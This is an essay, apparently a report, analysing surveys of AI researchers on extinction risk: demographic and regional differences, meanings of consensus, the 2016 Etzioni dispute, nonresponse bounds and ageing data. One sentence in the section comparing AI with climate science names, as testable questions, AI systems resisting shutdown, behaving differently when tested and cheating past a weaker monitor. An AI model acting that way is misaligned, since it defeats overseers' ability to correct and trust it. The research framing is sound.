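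The UCL survey has similar results. O'Donovan and colleagues had predicted, from earlier work in feminist sociology, that marginalised researchers would have different priorities. Bias was the main worry for 8% of women, compared with 4% of men. Women also felt more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. The team tested for gender differences in people's main worries but reports none for existential risk. With about 670 women in the sample, the test would probably have detected a difference if women had named existential risk twice as often as men, though the team may not have reported every result.

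GovAI found a broader difference. On a scale from 0 to 3, men rated 13 governance issues an average of 0.28 points less important than women and people of other genders did, after the team controlled for employer, country and issue. The difference remained statistically significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. It is fairly large, since researchers as a whole rated the lowest-rated issue, US-China competition, only about 0.8 points below the highest-rated ones. But about nine in ten respondents were men, so the comparison group was only about 40 people.

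The 13 issues ranged from fairness in hiring to autonomous weapons, so a lower average among men doesn't show which dangers concern women more. Women may be more worried about AI in general, or more willing to choose high ratings. GovAI also asked how much people trusted various governments, companies and other organisations to develop AI in the public interest. If women expect more misuse because they distrust these organisations, they should have given lower trust ratings than men. Their ratings were 0.12 points lower, but chance could easily explain a gap that small.

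Gender differences have little effect on the overall results of the machine learning surveys because so few respondents are women. In a sample that is one-tenth women, even a 13-point gap raises the total by only about one point.

### Where researchers studied

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 10% among respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 5% among those with degrees from North America or Europe. Estimates varied little by employer. The median was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question.

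A median of 10% in one group and 5% in another may reflect much less than a twofold difference in concern, because nearly half of all respondents gave 10% or more. Suppose that a third of respondents had studied in Asia. If 51% of them and 45% of the others gave 10% or more, the medians would be 10% and 5%. That six-point gap would be barely large enough to rule out chance.

On the same survey's question about five long-run outcomes of HLMI, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region, which gives no sign of greater fear in Asia. People who had studied in Asia were, if anything, more hopeful. Their medians were 15% for "extremely good" and 10% for "on balance bad", compared with 10% and 15% for North America. Grace and colleagues emphasise the similarity between regions, which they take as evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk.

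In GovAI's 2019 survey, people with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those with first degrees from North America. The estimated difference is −0.47 on a logarithmic scale, which makes the expected wait about 38% shorter (e^−0.47 ≈ 0.62). Zhang and colleagues describe it as 49% shorter, which seems to be a mistake. If a North American graduate expected to wait 50 years, a similar Asian graduate would expect to wait about 31.

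Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25. Holm's method, which corrects for testing several predictors at once, would require the strongest of the seven in this analysis to reach about one in 140. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their predictors of timelines would remain statistically significant after this correction. But the 2016 survey found the same regional pattern in a different sample of authors, which makes the pattern more credible than it would be from the 2019 test alone.

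Even if the difference in timelines is real, it doesn't show a difference in perceived risk. GovAI's data showed no clear relationship between when people expected human-level AI and how good or bad they expected it to be.

GovAI's ratings of governance issues relate more closely to risk. The table shows average importance on the 0-to-3 scale by where people took their first degree, with the number of people in brackets.

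| Issue | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | 2.53 (23) | 2.19 (31) | 2.23 (42) |
| Preventing critical AI failures | 2.58 (22) | 2.57 (43) | 2.50 (41) |
| Risks from US–China competition | 2.26 (17) | 1.90 (39) | 1.59 (42) |
| Preventing surveillance abuses | 2.10 (27) | 2.50 (30) | 2.81 (42) |

People who had studied in China were more concerned about competition between the US and China than people who had studied in Europe, but the average for China comes from only 17 people. By a rough calculation, this difference would not remain statistically significant after correcting for all 39 comparisons (13 issues across three pairs of regions). The difference on surveillance, which concerned people who had studied in Europe more, probably would.

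The groups hardly differed on critical failures. People who had studied in China rated value alignment as somewhat more important than the others, but chance could explain this. They were also less familiar with AI safety research than people who had studied in the United States, and they trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more. There is no sign that they rated alignment as less important, which they should have done if unfamiliarity and trust in companies made people dismiss the problem of controlling AI.

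### Where researchers work

Results for people who studied in Asia mostly describe people who have left. In the 2024 survey behind *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 265 of the AI researchers came from Asia but only 98 lived there, so at least 167 (63%) had moved elsewhere. Researchers who emigrate may have different views from those who stay, and they work among different colleagues and read different news. Zhang and colleagues also cite an estimate that inferring nationality from a first degree can be wrong for up to 20% of people.

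Very few respondents in these surveys work in China. GovAI asked researchers in the United States and China about their trust in the two countries' armed forces, and only 10 of the 126 ratings came from people working in China. In the NLP survey, residents of China made up 3% of respondents, or about ten people, compared with 9% of ACL members. India and Japan each made up about 1%, compared with 5% of members. Michael and colleagues noticed the problem while the survey was still open and e-mailed many of the most prolific authors, including many in Asia, but received few replies.

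Research shows that machine learning researchers in China and the United States form largely separate communities, at least in whose papers they cite, so their opinions could differ too. Respondents in the United States and Europe did differ on whether models trained only on text could understand language, with 61% agreeing in the United States and 31% in Europe.

The UCL survey had the widest geographical range, with respondents in 92 countries. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. In total, 714 respondents (17%) worked in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of them in China or India. But the questionnaire was only in English, and the team invited only people who had published in English.

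The AI Impacts, GovAI and NLP teams also recruited through English-language venues, so their results are weak evidence about the views of researchers who publish mainly in Chinese. A better survey would invite authors from Chinese-language journals and conferences and offer the questions in Chinese. The translators would need to test the wording, since even small changes to the English questions have altered people's estimates of extinction risk.

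The UCL team could do part of this work with its existing data. Its sample includes at least 300 people working in China, but O'Donovan and colleagues don't break down respondents' main worries by country. That breakdown would show what share of the researchers in China put existential risk first, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

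## What would count as a consensus

Writers with opposite views on AI risk both say that experts agree with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Karanam asks in a headline whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers, "Our survey suggests not". Both cite real survey results, but they reach different conclusions partly because "consensus" can mean several things.

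### Three kinds of agreement

Experts could agree about AI catastrophe in at least three ways:

- Most of them accept a stated proposition, such as "AI could cause human extinction".
- Their estimates of the probability lie close together.
- They agree on what to do, for example that companies should slow down.

A group can have one kind of agreement without the others. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90%. They all accept that AI could cause extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely it is. Even if all ten had answered 5%, they might still disagree about whether to slow AI development, because some think a delay would achieve nothing.

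There is no accepted threshold for how many people must accept a proposition before it counts as a consensus. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field finds "broad consensus" that some AI systems may, now or in future, have a welfare that people should care about. Of the participants, 57% agreed and 21% disagreed. Climate scientists usually reserve the word "consensus" for figures above 90%. The strength of the proposition matters too. Almost everyone could accept that extinction from AI isn't strictly impossible, but a government would learn very little from that agreement.

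AI researchers' estimates of the risk are far apart, whether we compare them by percentage points or by ratio. The choice of measure can change whether two estimates count as close. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, but the second is a hundred times the first. Estimates of 40% and 60% differ by 20 points, but the second is only one and a half times the first. The ratio matters more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability.

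Researchers sometimes agree on what to do. In GovAI's 2019 survey, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 31% would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons. These respondents objected to a specific activity, whereas the 68% who wanted a higher priority for AI safety may have had very different projects in mind. In 2023, conference authors were almost evenly split on the pace of development.

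The computer scientist Bart Selman wrote in slides for a talk that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that there was "no consensus on what should be done". He contrasted this with the Asilomar meeting of 1975, where biologists agreed on rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Laboratories could already do those experiments, so the biologists could match each type to a precaution, whereas AI researchers would have to agree on precautions for machines that nobody had built.

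### Why climate scientists can agree

In September 2019, researchers invited 10,929 Earth scientists to take a survey on global warming, and 2,780 responded. Of the 2,548 who answered the main question, 91.1% attributed the warming mostly to human activity, according to Louisiana State University's summary, *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*. Agreement rose with expertise. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) found 98.7% agreement among 153 confirmed climate experts, and 100% among those who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years.

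These scientists agree on the cause of warming that has already happened, and rival explanations lead to different predictions. If a brighter sun had caused the warming, the upper atmosphere should have warmed along with the Earth's surface. If greenhouse gases caused it, the upper atmosphere should have cooled, and measurements show that it has. Lynas (2021) points out that a consensus doesn't strictly prove a statement about the physical world, but that testing can rule out other explanations. A climate scientist who doubted that humans caused the warming therefore had a way to show that colleagues were wrong.

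Nobody can test a 5% chance of extinction in this way, because the event could happen only once. If humanity survives, that won't refute either the person who said 5% or the one who said 0.1%. But researchers can test some of the beliefs behind these numbers. They can check whether AI systems resist being switched off, whether they behave differently when they detect a test, and how often a weaker system catches a stronger one cheating. Experts could come to agree on these questions much as climate scientists did, although they would still have to judge how far results from today's systems apply to future ones.

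### "Experts agree that AI could end humanity"

The argument for this claim usually goes as follows:

1. Many researchers find an AI catastrophe plausible.
2. The typical researcher gives extinction a probability above zero.
3. Leading researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction.
4. People who do any of these things regard AI as a serious threat to humanity's survival, and they make up most of the field.
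5. Therefore, experts agree that AI could end humanity.

The first three premises are true, but the fourth is false. In the survey of language researchers, only 36% found a catastrophe plausible, and it was one that most of humanity might survive. The non-zero medians are better evidence, since they mean that more than half of the respondents gave the outcome some chance. But someone who answers 1% may consider the danger remote, and the most quoted question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered. The conclusion is true of most respondents only if "could" means "might conceivably" and "end humanity" includes disempowerment, and few readers of a headline would understand it that way.

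Signatures on a public statement are a different kind of evidence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The Center confirmed each signature by e-mail or personal contact, so there is little doubt that these people endorsed the sentence. It also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

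The list shows that some people in the field are concerned about extinction, but not how common that concern is. AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six AI venues in 2022 alone. Even if a thousand of them had signed, they would make up less than 5% of that group. The signatories also included many people who weren't AI researchers, such as philosophers, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia.

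The statement was also meant to "open up discussion", since people can find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, according to its preamble as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, similarly said that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 because it helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Public statements do this well because they show worried researchers that respected colleagues are worried too. They may also lead researchers to report more concern in later surveys, either because they feel freer to be honest or because they follow famous names.

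The treaty proposal supports its claim of a "broad consensus" by citing the 2023 statement, remarks by Bengio and company leaders, and a result from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In that survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The other 62% gave it less than 10%, so the result is weak support for a consensus. The survey also found that 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, which better supports the proposal's claim that the threat "should be addressed".

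These surveys do support a weaker claim, that most of the machine learning authors who answered did not rule out human extinction or a comparable loss of power. Depending on the question, between 38% and about half of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

### "Experts do not fear extinction"

The opposite argument is shorter:

1. Few researchers name existential risk as their main worry.
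2. The median probability of extinction is low, at 5% or less.
3. People who fear something either name it first or think it fairly likely.
4. Therefore, experts do not fear extinction.

Researchers can be worried about an AI catastrophe even if they think it is unlikely and consider other problems more pressing. A homeowner who fears a fire may pay for insurance every year, although the chance of a fire is well below 1% and the mortgage is a more pressing worry. And although the median answer is low, 47% of the answers to the most quoted question were 10% or more.

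O'Donovan and colleagues go further and infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. But 51% of the same respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. Most people would not consider a machine with roughly human breadth of ability a normal technology, although AGI need not be superintelligent and some respondents may have expected it only in the distant future.

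The argument still supports the claims that few of the researchers who answered in mid-2024 put existential risk first and that the typical conference author thought extinction unlikely. The claim that survives from the opposite argument could also be true of the same people.

### The dispute of 2016

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, drew a similar conclusion from a poll. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his single question to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. Fellows are chosen for a long record of significant contributions. Etzioni asked them, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" He took his definition of superintelligence from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically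 every field.

Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In September 2016, Etzioni reported the result in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He combined the last two answers, which add up to 92.5%, and described superintelligence as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" for the people who gave them. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, soon repeated the conclusion, telling its readers that the experts were sceptical of Bostrom's predictions.

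Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, also worked on the first AI Impacts survey that year. Russell is a computer scientist, and AI Impacts presented his argument about badly specified goals to its respondents. He had answered Etzioni's poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reading counted him among the experts who saw no threat, although he had been warning about the danger publicly.

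Etzioni could draw a conclusion about danger from the fellows' answers about timing only by assuming that a disaster more than 25 years away is not a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that the same reasoning would dismiss the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also pointed out that three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually, so Etzioni could just as easily have made that his headline. At most, the poll shows that a quarter of those who replied had no reason to fear superintelligence, because they thought it would never exist.

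Dafoe and Russell's evidence also had weaknesses. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". That question was at least about harm, but only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. "On balance bad" also covers outcomes much milder than extinction. On average, the 29 respondents gave existential catastrophe an 8% chance.

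Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed with Dafoe and Russell that claims about AI risk should rest on data. He did not defend using predictions of when advanced AI will arrive to draw conclusions about how dangerous it will be.

### What the people who didn't answer could change

Even a well-worded question can't establish a consensus if most of the people invited don't answer it. In GovAI's survey 17% of those contacted responded, and 68% of those who answered the question about AI safety wanted it to have a higher priority. (Only 284 people answered that question, but suppose that they were typical of all 524 respondents.) If every person who stayed silent would have disagreed, the true share would be

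0.17 × 0.68 ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

If every silent person would have agreed, it would be

0.17 × 0.68 + 0.83 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the data therefore show only that the true share lies between about 12% and 95%. The width of this range always equals the nonresponse rate, so a survey with a response rate below 50% can never guarantee that a majority agrees, even if every respondent does. The range is even wider for the UCL result on existential risk. About 126 of the 99,516 people invited are known to have mentioned it, so the true share could be between 0.1% and 96%.

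It is more reasonable to assume that nonrespondents differ from respondents by a limited amount than to assume either extreme. If between 48% and 88% of nonrespondents would have agreed (20 points either side of the respondents' 68%), the true share is between 51% and 85%. Agreement would fall short of a majority only if fewer than 46% of nonrespondents would have agreed.

We can also set a limit by assuming that supporters were more likely to respond than others. Among respondents, the ratio of supporters to everyone else was 68 to 32, or about 2.1. If supporters were twice as likely to respond, the ratio among everyone invited would be half that, about 1.06, and supporters' true share would be 52%. If they were three times as likely, their share would be 41%. A threefold difference seems large for a long questionnaire on many subjects, so a majority for more safety research is probably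 real. But neither calculation supports a consensus of the kind found among climate scientists.

Comparing the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents is only a limited check for non-response bias. University researchers made up 80% of GovAI's respondents and 68% of its non-respondents. Suppose that 70% of university researchers and 60% of all others wanted safety to have higher priority. The average would then be 68% for respondents and 66.8% for non-respondents, and correcting for the difference would lower the overall figure by only one point. But this assumes that non-respondents hold the same views as respondents from the same background, which background data can't test.

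A better check would be to survey a random sample of 100 people who didn't respond, asking a single question, offering a generous payment and following up persistently. If 70 replied and 60% of them agreed, between 42 and 72 of the 100 would agree, depending on the views of the other 30. The possible level of agreement among everyone invited would then narrow from 12–95% to 46–71%, plus a sampling error of up to about eight points at each end. None of the large surveys of AI researchers has done this successfully.

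The climate survey has nearly the same problem, with bounds of 21% and 98% when calculated in the same way. But other evidence supports its result. Skeptical Science's *Consensus on consensus hits half a million downloads* reports that its team found 97% agreement in 2013 and later combined its work with six other studies. The 2013 team read the abstracts of published papers, so its result didn't depend on who answers questionnaires. Machine learning papers rarely take a position on extinction, so a similar study of them would find very little to count.

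### Whose agreement should count

In climate science, it is fairly clear who the experts are. The causes of global warming are the subject of a field with its own journals, and LSU reports that agreement was lowest (84.1%) among economic geologists, who study mineral deposits rather than the atmosphere. No field covers the whole question of whether AI will cause extinction, because the answer depends on what future systems will be able to do, whether people can control them, and how companies and governments will behave.

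People who build AI systems know most about what the systems can do, but that doesn't make them good forecasters. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* after a decade in the field, wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her, even as she updated her predictions. Builders may also have money at stake. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political interest in the technology they assess. That would include safety researchers, since their funding depends on other people taking the danger seriously.

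Safety specialists have studied the arguments most closely, but many of them may have entered the field because they were already worried. If we define the experts as the people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe, we partly select them for their opinion. Greater agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than the greater agreement among climatologists in the LSU survey.

Trained forecasters have a record that others can check, but mostly on questions settled within a few years. Skill at predicting next year's election may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

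One solution is to ask each group only about what it knows. Suppose builders put the chance that AI systems will be capable of overpowering humanity by 2050 at 50%. Safety specialists, assuming such systems exist, give a 20% chance that someone loses control of one. Forecasters and historians, assuming that happens, give a 30% chance that governments and companies fail to contain it. The combined estimate is

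0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%.

The numbers are invented, and real answers would vary within each group. Presenting answers this way could show readers where experts disagree. Two people who say 3% and 8% might disagree only about whether governments would react in time, and engineers have no special knowledge of that.

### Agreement among people who read the same things

If many people reach the same conclusion independently, their agreement is strong evidence. Suppose that 101 experts answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they all copy their answer from the same book.

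Surveys of AI researchers probably fall somewhere between these cases. Even a little dependence between respondents' errors greatly reduces the benefit of a large sample. If the errors of any two respondents had a correlation of 0.1, averaging the 1,321 answers to the most quoted extinction question would reduce error no more than averaging ten independent answers.

It is unclear how much AI researchers' views depend on shared sources. Most participants in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so they can't all have taken their views from the safety literature. News coverage also seems to have had a limited effect. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety published its statement, yet the median estimate stayed at 5% and the mean rose by only half a percentage point. But researchers may share assumptions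 even if they don't share sources. Most machine learning authors have similar training and work with similar systems, so they could all overlook or overrate the same danger.

Some methods are designed to produce agreement, including the Delphi method used in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Its 272 experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments and regulators. Seeing the group's answers between rounds can correct mistakes, but it also makes the experts' final answers less independent.

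Agreement based on a shared source is still good evidence if people have checked the source for themselves. Mathematicians who accept a theorem may all rely on one proof, but each of them could have found an error in it. Climate scientists share data too, but different teams have confirmed the warming with thermometers, satellites and ocean buoys. Respondents can examine the arguments about AI extinction but have no comparable measurements to check them against.

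### What older surveys can say about 2026

The surveys with the clearest questions and sampling frames date from 2019 to 2024. Their results can go out of date because researchers change their minds or because new people join the field. If the number of AI authors grows by 20% a year, at least 42% of those active after three years are newcomers. If 47% of the original group and 60% of the newcomers give extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10% or more, the overall share would rise from 47% to about 52% even if nobody changed their mind.

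Opinions about timing can change fast. According to Grace and colleagues, the date by which researchers gave HLMI an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Estimates of extinction risk hardly changed in the same period, and the median for the worst outcome in the five-outcome question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Given this stability, researchers' estimates of the risk may not have risen much since 2023, despite three years of rapid progress. They could still have changed, because the systems of 2026 can do things that most respondents in 2023 had only imagined.

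Kestin and Soares say the age of the 2023 figures may be one reason their Harvard audience gave much higher estimates in 2026. The audience and the question also differed, so nobody can tell how much the age of the figures contributed.

Recent warnings from prominent researchers don't establish a consensus. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI with human feedback, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) covered another prominent researcher's warning the same month. But nearly half of the conference authors had already given a probability of 10% or more in 2023, to an outcome that included disempowerment as well as death.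 The 2026 figure made news because of who gave it, and it doesn't show that the field's opinion had changed. The majority for slowing or stopping frontier development that Sandle reported in November 2026 doesn't show this either, because it isn't clear who took part in that survey.

Climate research offers a better model. The 2019 survey used the same method as one from 2009, so it could show that agreement had risen from 80% to 91%, and from 47% to 84% among economic geologists. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, also surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can distinguish changes in opinion from changes in the panel's membership. A similar panel drawn at random from AI authors, with a few questions on extinction, worries and pace repeated every six months, would make it possible to tell whether researchers' views in 2026 differ from those in 2023.
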